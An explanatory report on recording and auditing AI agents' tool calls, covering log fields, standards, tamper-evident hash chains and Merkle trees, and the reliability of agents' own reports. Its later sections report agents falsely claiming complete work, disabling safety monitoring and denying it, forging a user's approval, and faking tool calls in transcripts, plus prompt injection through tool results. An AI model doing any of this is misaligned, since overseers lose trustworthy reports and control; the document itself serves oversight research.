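CrewAI and n8n therefore provide the best evidence about the methods. The scanner did better than flagging everything on both, most clearly on n8n, but scored below 0.45 on each. The labels are also uncertain, because the language models that produced them agreed with each other less on these two sources than on the MCP servers. A tool list can help someone decide where to look, but the results do not support using an automatic scan of the list to certify that an agent's access is appropriate.

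An agent can also need every tool on its list and still have too much access through one of them. The law firm's document agent needs "send_email", so a check for unnecessary tools should not flag it, even though the agent can use it to email anyone. To find the excess access, a reviewer would have to see the limits on the tool's arguments as well as its name, and know what the firm wanted the agent to do.

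## How is a record of tool use made and protected?

A tool list exists before a run begins, so to learn what the agent did, an auditor needs entries that a system wrote during the run. Several systems can write these entries, and each has different information.

### Where to record a tool call

| Recording point | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the text that goes to the model, the model's calls and the results it gets back | Whether the outside effect matched the result; what a script does once it is running |
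| Tool gateway, which checks calls before they run | The arguments, the decision to allow or block the call, and the tool's output | Calls that take another route; often the user's original request |
| Authorization server | Who asked for a permission, what it covered, who approved it and when it ended | Whether the agent used the permission, and how |
| The tool's own service | The request as it arrived, and what the service did with it | Calls that something blocked earlier; the reason for the call |

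The law firm's mail gateway belongs in the last row because it handles only emails, at the point of delivery. Suppose the document agent ran a small program that sent an email directly. The harness would log the instruction to run the program, but no "send_email" call. The mail gateway would still log the delivery, since every external email passes through it.

The harness nevertheless has the most information, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that it should log more than tool calls. A harness also moves material in and out of the model's prompt. In a long run, for instance, it may replace the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction). They cite a test in which compaction methods kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If Alvarez had first told the agent not to send drafts outside the firm, the summary might have dropped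 that instruction. With only a log of tool calls, an auditor would then think the agent had disobeyed Alvarez. If the harness had also logged the compaction, the auditor could see that the instruction was missing from the prompt when the agent sent the email, and might hold a different person responsible for the fault.

The drawback of the harness is that the team running the agent usually controls it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records. The service would record the request it received, not the request the agent reported making. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own log is useful for monitoring, but argue that it cannot give a third party evidence that would hold up if the agent's operator later denied it. Their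 proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF.

Surapani and colleagues recommend authorising and recording each tool call, because each call has two separate histories. One is how authority passed from the user, through the deployer and any intermediate agents, to the tool. The other is where the content that prompted the call came from. The record needs both because what a tool returns can contain instructions. For example, an agent reading an inbox may find an email telling it to forward confidential files, and may comply. A record of authority alone would trace the forwarding back to the user, who never asked for it.

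### What an entry needs to contain

One missing field can prevent an audit from reaching a verdict, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that a computer can check. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries has, the only possible verdict is "undecidable". For example, if the logs didn't record the recipient, an auditor could not say whether the law firm had followed its approval policy.

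The most obvious fields to record are each call's arguments and results. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides these further into the call the model proposed, the command that ran and its effect. These can differ, for example if a gateway removes an attachment before an email is sent. The identifier that links a result to its call also makes forgery harder. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. Planting one line of text made a simple check on the source of content miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the call that produced it prevented this.

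The same study found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. An approval entry should record who gave the approval and when. Bindschaedler and colleagues also include the prompt that the person saw, which is sensible because approving "python3 setup.py" is weaker evidence of consent than approving a named recipient and file. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how often the agent has used each approval, which would show if it had reused the approval for one email to send a second.

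Permissions need their own history because they change during a run. For each change, Kühlewind and Birkholz would record the old permission, the new one, the event that caused it and the person or system responsible. By replaying these entries in order, an auditor could work out what the document agent was allowed to do at 10:02:14. The auditor could not tell from the grant's number alone that an administrator had revoked it a second earlier.

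When an agent retries a tool call, the log should record each attempt separately, including those that failed. Missing entries are harder to interpret. If a log has no entry for an approval step, the step may never have happened, or it may have happened without any system recording it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might distinguish these cases, but they treat the problem as unsolved.

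The chain of delegation matters most when several organisations' agents take part. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user must find out which agent departed from the request. Their sample entry for an action therefore lists every party in the chain, starting with the user, and identifies the earlier event that led to the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also record how much authority each agent passed on.

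An auditor also needs to know which software was running. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators must establish which version of the model was live, which settings it had and who approved its release, but in many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging each approval and waiver as a separate event, with the reasons for it. Their audit trail covers a model's training, release and monitoring, so it complements a log of tool calls but cannot replace one.

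Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their record to leave out the model's reasoning, because its form varies between models, it may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

### What the standards cover so far

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how software reports its activity to monitoring systems. It organises the reports into traces, each covering one request, and spans, each covering one operation within a request, such as a tool call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a span can carry the tool's name, the call's identifier, the arguments, the result and the definitions of the tools available to the agent. A firm that collected all of this would have its agent's tool list and most of the agent's action history.

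Many firms will collect less. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, notes that capturing content is optional and that support varies between programming languages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also lets existing integrations keep their old format, from version 1.36 or earlier, unless someone switches them to the newest one. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.38 added definitions and call details for tools, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. An integration left on its default setting may therefore omit them. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, where they still have "Development" status, so field names could change again.

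MCP leaves logging largely to the people who use it. Its July 2026 release lets a company use its existing staff identity service to control centrally which agents can connect to which systems. But the protocol has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, as Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. Two MCP servers could both follow the protocol and keep very different logs. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions reduce this problem by defining spans for both ends of a connection and a way to pass a shared identifier between them, but they help only if the organisations at both ends adopt them.

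The IETF's work starts from identity and permission. The draft *AI-Auth* has the full title *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026, the IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads, WIMSE, had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. In the July version that the group adopted, Kasselman and colleagues require durable, tamper-evident audit logs. Each log must record at least the following:

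- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or remedy, and its cause

This minimum would show that the document agent had permission to send an email, but not necessarily where the email went, because "action requested" could be recorded as just "send email" and the list does not include the result. The draft also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, which would require recording much more than the minimum.

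| Information | OpenTelemetry's AI attributes | Minimum in the July IETF draft | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Optional | Only the "action requested" | Yes |
| Result | Optional, for successful calls | No | Yes, including errors |
| Authorization decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | No | Not as a separate item | Yes, with the prompt shown |
| Delegation | Links between operations | The agent and whoever it acts for | The requesting agent, its log entry and the authority it passed on |

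OpenTelemetry and the IETF draft have almost opposite gaps because developers created OpenTelemetry to find faults in software, while security engineers wrote the draft to control access. A firm could combine them by using the same correlation identifier in both.

The entries have no agreed common format. *AI-Auth* leaves the format to implementers, according to a separate proposal submitted to the IETF that suggests a signed record of each authorization decision. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes another format, with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. The IETF proposal *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* would start organised work on the subject, including a shared data model.

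### Making changes detectable

An administrator can edit an ordinary log to change a recipient's address without leaving a trace. Tamper-evident designs let someone else detect such an edit, though they do not prevent it. Most of them start with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody has found a practical way to create two different inputs with the same output.

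A hash chain computes a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function, e_i is entry number i, and h_i is the value stored beside that entry. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the document agent's log has three entries. It reads a file (e_1), sends the email of 4 March (e_2) and reads another file (e_3). With invented and shortened hashes, the log stores:

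- h_1 = H(e_1, h_0) = 51c8
- h_2 = H(e_2, h_1) = e07b
- h_3 = H(e_3, h_2) = 2a94

Later, someone changes the recipient in e_2 to hide a misdirected email. An auditor checks each entry by recomputing its hash from the entry and the stored value before it.

| What the person changes | Auditor's check of entry 2 | Auditor's check of entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient | Fails: the result is 90d3, but the log has e07b | Passes |
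| The recipient and h_2 | Passes, because the log now has 90d3 | Fails: the result is f61e, but the log has 2a94 |
| The recipient, h_2 and h_3 | Passes | Passes |

Each repair moves the break to the next entry, until no entries remain. A chain therefore catches careless edits and edits by someone who cannot change the later entries. It does not catch an administrator who recomputes everything from e_2 onwards, which takes a computer very little time. It also does not catch someone who deletes e_3 and h_3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

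The auditor's software must also write each entry in exactly the same form as the logging software did. Swapping the order of two fields changes the hash even though the meaning is the same, so it would look like tampering. Sharif and Bindschaedler et al. both specify a fixed form for this reason.

#### Signatures

A digital signature makes the third edit in the table harder. The logging system signs h_3 with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who rewrites the chain but lacks the private key cannot sign the new final hash.

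If the team that runs the agent also controls the signing key, it can rewrite the log, recompute the hash chain and sign the result. The signature then shows an outsider that the log came from the team's system, but not that the team left it unaltered. Nian and colleagues rate integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chaining and signatures. A log that the team had rewritten and re-signed could still get the highest rating, so an auditor needs to ask who holds the key as well as whether there is one.

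A signature on a log entry does not show which software produced the entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest adding attestation, which is evidence of which program and configuration the system was running when it made the entry. This would help an auditor detect that someone had replaced the logging software with a modified version.

#### A checkpoint held by another party

The firm can solve most of the remaining problem by sending h_3 at 10:05 to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor. If anyone later changes e_2, the rebuilt chain will end in f61e, while the auditor still has 2a94. Deleting e_3 would also be detectable, because no entry in the log would then match h_3. The auditor stores only 32 bytes and does not need to see the entries until there is a dispute.

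A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it, so someone who edits the email's entry at 10:03 can rebuild the chain before the auditor receives anything. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for such edits but don't rule them out. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that once an intruder has taken over the computer that writes the log, such methods can protect only the earlier entries and can't guarantee that new ones are true.

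A dishonest firm could keep two versions of its log and show a different one to each auditor. The auditors would discover this if they compared checkpoints, so it helps if several parties can see the same checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways of providing this, including their own, which publishes checkpoints on a blockchain. They consider hash chains and storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits. They note that two organisations that already trust the same outside timestamping service or public log may find that option cheaper and simpler. They consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

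#### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking one entry among thousands, because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the checkpoint. A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing entries in pairs. For the document agent's three entries, the firm first computes a hash of each:

- a = H(e_1)
- b = H(e_2)
- c = H(e_3)

It then combines them in pairs. Since the number of entries is odd, Bindschaedler and colleagues' software would use the last one twice:

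- left = H(a, b)
- right = H(c, c)
- root = H(left, right)

The firm gives the root to the outside party as the checkpoint. To prove later that the email's entry was in the log, the firm gives the auditor e_2, a and right. The auditor computes b from e_2, combines it with a to get left, and combines left with right to recompute the root. If the result matches the checkpoint, the auditor can tell that the entry is the one the firm committed to, without seeing the other two entries.

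The proof grows slowly because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. A log of 10,000 entries needs 14 levels, so its proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same proof size for PunkGo, a system that logs agents' actions on a user's own computer. PunkGo can also produce a consistency proof, which shows that today's log begins with exactly the same entries as an earlier version. Public logs of website certificates use the same tree structure.

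### Three designs from 2026

The designs that use these methods are fast, at least in their developers' tests. The slowest is Aegis, the tool gateway that Nian and colleagues use to show that auditable control is practical. Aegis checks the arguments of each call for signs of risk, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the arguments, the output and the decision in a signed hash chain.

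In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. These figures exclude the time a person takes to review a held call. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped about six of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is less informative than the timing, because an attacker who had studied Aegis might use different attacks. Aegis's log identifies the agent and session behind each call, but not the full chain of delegation that led to it.

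The Agent Flight Recorder records actions but does not decide whether to allow them. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and added 512 bytes, or roughly 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. Publishing a checkpoint every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these figures on synthetic workloads and a test blockchain, and checked the overhead on real traces from the coding agent SWE-agent.

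The recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. This confirms that the software works as intended, but the mathematics of hashing nearly guarantees such a result. A comparison of search methods is better evidence of the value of good entries. When investigators' queries used the recorder's separate fields to find calls that a safety rule had checked, every result was relevant, compared with about one in 77 for a plain text search. For delegated actions, about one in 13 of the text search's results was relevant.

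PunkGo is designed for a person who runs an agent at home, where no company keeps a log. Agents have to submit their actions to a small trusted program, which checks their permissions and adds each action to a Merkle tree. Zhang reports that the program has a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds, can handle about 400 actions a second and withstood attempts to break its rules in tests. However, anyone with full administrative access to the computer, who on a home computer is usually the user, could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The log can therefore help users check on their agents, but it gives a bank or a court little reason to believe the user. Outside checkpoints would help, but Zhang has left them for later work.

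These times are not directly comparable because Aegis's figure includes a network request and a policy check, whereas the Flight Recorder's covers little more than writing and hashing an entry. All three are short enough that speed is a poor reason not to keep a protected log. The tests did not measure the cost of storing full arguments and results securely for years, or of paying people to examine them.

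### Entries that nobody wrote

Hash chains, signatures, checkpoints and Merkle trees protect the integrity of a record, but they don't show that it is complete. If the document agent sends a second email through a route that the harness does not log, there is no entry to hash, and the chain, signature and checkpoint will all still be valid. These methods also preserve a false entry as reliably as a true one, a weakness that researchers have tested directly.

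Most designers accept that their records may be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not attempt completeness. Shah and Kathrotia tested their own harness software on 240 runs with deliberately inserted faults, and it caught violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. They still regard two problems as open: unlogged routes, and attackers who flood a log with so many events that it drops some. Zhang claims completeness for PunkGo, but only for actions that go through its permission checks.

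Numbering the entries consecutively helps a little, because a jump from 18 to 20 shows that an entry is missing, but it doesn't reveal actions that were never numbered. It is better to restrict how the agent can reach the outside world. If the document agent's computer can do so only through the mail gateway, the agent cannot send an email that the gateway doesn't log. The auditor can then compare the gateway's log with the agent's and look for deliveries that the agent's log doesn't include. This works for email because it leaves the firm by a single route, but an agent that can browse the web and run code has many more routes.

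Investigators can recover only some of the evidence once it is missing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, which removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed only 21% to 24% correctly, although the alternative methods did no better than about 4%. Even a perfect score would show only which agent wrote the text, not whether the email had gone out or whether Alvarez had approved it.

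## Can the agent's own account, or its own log, be trusted?

The model writes an agent's closing message and the harness writes its log, so each can be wrong when the other is right.

### What agents say they did

In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders in the training process that rewarded attempts for looking successful, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

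The best evidence of how often agents misreport their everyday work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled real conversations between developers and coding agents, chose one work report from each, and compared its claims with the agent's recorded steps. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the steps contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

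Invented actions seem to be fairly rare. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the old version.

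A list of successful tool calls would not expose either error. The law firm's document agent could tell Alvarez that it had sent the signed contract when it had sent an earlier draft, and its log would still show a successful call to "send_email". Someone would have to compare the hash of the attachment with the hash of the signed version to catch the mistake. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took a median of three more messages from the user and more than five minutes of the agent's time.

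Smyth and colleagues ran a more controlled test, called OverclaimBench. They asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service, and to report what the review had covered. Each set was small enough for the model to process at once and contained one to four planted defects. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

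| What the agent did | Runs | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, but the admission gave users a reason to look again. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, and their users had no such warning.

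The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a follow-up with six Claude and GPT models, more capable models were no more honest about their gaps. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to subagents led to more complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose that they were incomplete.

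These rates come from long and tedious reviews, which Smyth and colleagues chose partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results therefore show that false reports are common under demanding conditions, not that most agents' reports are false. The rates also depend on a language model's judgement of whether each agent disclosed its gaps. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the false reports, because an agent can claim to have finished a tedious task without the effort of finishing it, and a grader who sees only the final message can't tell the difference. They did not test this explanation.

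### Why the measured rates differ so much

Developers' own figures can be hundreds of times lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model's final account contradicted its work in 0.18% of training episodes. An automatic classifier produced this figure by flagging only clear-cut cases, and the percentage is of all episodes, not just those in which the agent left something undone. The classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, which suggests some improvement.

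Opus 4.6 did much worse when prompts called for a capability it didn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 avoided making something up in only 26% of these cases, compared with 85% for Mythos Preview. Earlier models often wrote out imaginary tool calls and results as if they were real. The contrast is similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier flagged 0.46% of its training episodes, but 65% of its code summaries were dishonest, against 5% for Fable 5, according to another Anthropic system card cited in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

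A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and what they divided it by. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. This does not mean that 23% of sessions contained an inaccurate self-report. How researchers judge the reports also matters. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for AI research agents, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also warns that almost all the evidence on research agents' reports comes from expert review or a single model acting as judge.

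### False approvals and false habits

False statements can do more damage when another check relies on them. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by misrepresenting what the user wanted. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the agent made up a quotation from the user approving it. In another, a subagent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. The main agent then tried to start a new subagent with a message written as if it came from the user, but an automatic check blocked the command.

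A harness that logged either message word for word would have produced an accurate log containing a forged approval. The log would be reliable evidence that the agent wrote the words, but not that a person agreed to anything. Showing that a person agreed requires a grant from a separate system, such as g-5531.

Agents' descriptions of their general behaviour can also be unreliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their own habits with their behaviour on everyday tasks. When asked how they present their corrections, the models chose "explicit admission" in 96% of answers, but on average they did this in only 23% of observed cases. They also said in 98% of answers that they delivered complete, usable work, but they did so 57% of the time. The models often acknowledged some bad habits, such as failing to visibly check their results. Even so, an auditor who wants to know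 whether an agent admits its mistakes should look at what it did after making some.

Software can catch many false claims by comparing an agent's report with its recorded steps. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which a model uses their classification of false claims as a guide. It found 87% of the false claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a simple request to find false claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

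Such a detector needs accurate records to compare with the report, and agents have tried to interfere with those records too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR examined an incident in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents tested ways to tamper with their transcripts, which they expected a scoring system to inspect. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

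### Can an outsider check the harness's log?

Dai and colleagues asked whether someone who was not present at a run could check the harness's log without having to trust the harness. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check this way. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote and added to.

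A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company then repeated the exercise, agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that passed. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but not these verdicts. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so it excluded Claude Code. Still, an outside record is a distinctive feature, and two models searching separately would probably not both have missed it in all 16 frameworks.

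Adding a hash chain would not have fixed this, because it reveals only changes made after an entry is written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made the agent write false logs. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

Logs can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, which Dai and colleagues ran unmodified, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same with some calls whose arguments it rejects. In one set of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 logs were missing tool calls as a result.

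Each of these logs looks complete. If the document agent's log had the same fault, it could omit an attempt to send the client's file to a different address, and an auditor would have no reason to suspect it. Most harnesses' logs were more reliable. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered logs and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them written by SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a log alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

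### How much can a careful reader tell?

Since the logs offer no guarantee, the next best option is to have an expert or a capable model look for problems. Dai and colleagues built a benchmark, Hearsay, to test whether experts and models notice when something is wrong. They ran five harnesses on 14 software tasks. Eight tasks recreated real production failures, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. They did the first 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, repeated them all with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and did another 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

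Three models and several panels of volunteers read the logs and answered questions about what steps the agent had taken, which software fault it had tried to repair, whether it had succeeded, and whether anyone had altered the log. Readers also had the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to quote the passages that supported their answers, and a mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage.

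To test whether readers could detect tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs from the first set of runs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy.

| Reader | Named the software fault | Citations not resting on the agent's own words | The reader's own estimate of that share | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
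| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not tested | Not tested | 37% | 10% |

The logs were clearly useful, since none of the models named the fault in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. The figures in the table may be a little high, because people who re-marked a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that had marked them first.

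The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. All three overestimated how many of their citations had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Even the true figures are generous, because they count tool output that the harness had filed. Between 4% and 15% of the models' quotations did not appear in the material. An AI auditor with this weakness could present the agent's statement that "all tests pass" as independent confirmation that they had.

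Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs. False alarms matter a great deal when tampering is rare. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 logs, ten of them altered. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about five of the ten, along with about 50 unaltered logs, so roughly one in 11 of its alarms would be correct. About one in 50 of Gemini's alarms would be correct.

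The size of the alteration made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5, but the type could matter. Dai and colleagues gave two of the models the false logs that aider had written, along with accurate logs of the same tasks, and asked directly whether each was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs with an invented sentence, and DeepSeek flagged 11. Neither could distinguish logs with a missing reply from accurate ones. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Most people open a log to find out what happened, which is when a false sentence is most likely to go unnoticed.

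### Comparing the log with an independent record

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have a second system record the run independently. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded events at both points. A logging program stored each request to the model and each reply, along with every process that started and every file that changed. The harness couldn't write to this record, and on the GPT-5.5 runs it could reach the network only through the logging program.

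When the model readers were given the independent record, they named the fault about as often as before, and most of what they quoted from it was still the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues therefore used ordinary software to compare the two accounts entry by entry, in both directions. An entry found only in the independent record is an omission from the log, and an entry found only in the log has been added or changed. If the document agent's model had requested two emails and its harness had logged one, the software would report the missing email as an omission.

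The fairest test used the GPT-5.5 runs, because Dai and colleagues had fixed every rule before those runs took place. The software examined one log at a time, as an auditor would, with no unaltered copy for comparison. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. On two more harnesses, run later under the same rules, the software caught 52 of 56 alterations, and the check for added or changed entries raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered logs.

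An earlier test on the DeepSeek runs shows why it matters to set the rules before reading the logs. The software caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, even with the exceptions Dai and colleagues had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause. When the researchers added exceptions after reading the logs, the number of false alarms fell to one. A firm adopting the method should expect to make similar adjustments for each new log format, although the rules for splitting a format into entries took only 15 to 26 lines of code.

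Dai and colleagues also gave a model the full set of rules and asked it to add false entries that the software would miss. The model found one loophole and got 35 entries through. A one-line repair closed the loophole, and all 50 of the model's attempts in the next round failed. However, the stricter version wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

Keeping an independent record also takes storage. The record has to be slightly larger than the logs it checks, and the version that Dai and colleagues stored was almost three times their size.

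### What an independent record can miss

A record of messages between the harness and the model is not enough if the harness also gives the model false results. Dai and colleagues tested this with a program that changed a failing test result into a passing one before it reached the model or the log, so both accounts contained the same false result. But the other half of the independent record stored the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no alarms in 14 runs where results were not falsified.

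An exit code can show that a program failed, but not what the program printed or which address an email went to. The method also doesn't cover the end of a run, because the harness never sends the last tool result back to the model. For the document agent's emails, the mail gateway's log would be a better source.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the independent record is honest. If the law firm's agent team controlled both the harness and the logging program, it could rewrite both accounts to match. The company that supplies the model may keep its own copy of each call, which can serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs and found that they matched the independent record exactly. Without that copy, the comparison shows an outsider only that the firm's two accounts agree.

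The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a controlled environment with one operator. An agent that works for days, browses the web and hands tasks to another company's agent would be much harder to enclose. The results support the narrower conclusion that, in a controlled environment with one operator, a simple comparison with an independent record detects altered logs far better than a capable reader who has only the log.

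### Finding the mistake in a long log

Even an accurate log can run to thousands of entries, and an investigator still has to find the one where the agent went wrong. Hearsay's high scores for naming the fault don't show that models can find that entry, because the fault was the software bug that the agent was trying to repair. An agent might identify the right bug and then make its own mistake 40 steps later.

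Other benchmarks address that problem directly. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, in which the task is to read the record of a failed run by cooperating agents and identify which agent caused the failure and at what step. TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reason about an agent's trace and locate the problems in it. Two 2026 successors also concern multi-agent systems. *AgenTracer* is about identifying which agent is causing a failure, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* is a benchmark for methods that assign responsibility for one.

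Dai and colleagues object that work of this kind takes the log as given. Suppose a SWE-agent run goes wrong because the model misunderstands a refusal that the harness never logged. The decisive step is then missing, and even a perfect reader of the log would have to blame a later one. A method's score on such a benchmark is therefore an upper limit on how well it would do with logs that may be incomplete. The Hearsay results are also a reason for caution about a model's explanations, since a model can name the right fault and still be wrong about what its answer is based on.

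### Linking claims to evidence

Investigators often start with a claim in the agent's final message, rather than a failure, and want to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for working backwards from such a claim. A tracing program runs beside the agent, copies the session's transcript unchanged and divides it into records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into units of work and larger phases, and draws labelled links between them. One link might show that a command produced a file, another that a test checked it, and a third that the result supports a claim.

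For Alvarez, such a tool could link the sentence "I've sent the signed contract to outside counsel" to the "send_email" call, the attached file and the step where the agent chose that file. If the agent had attached an earlier draft, Alvarez could find the error by following the links, without reading the whole log.

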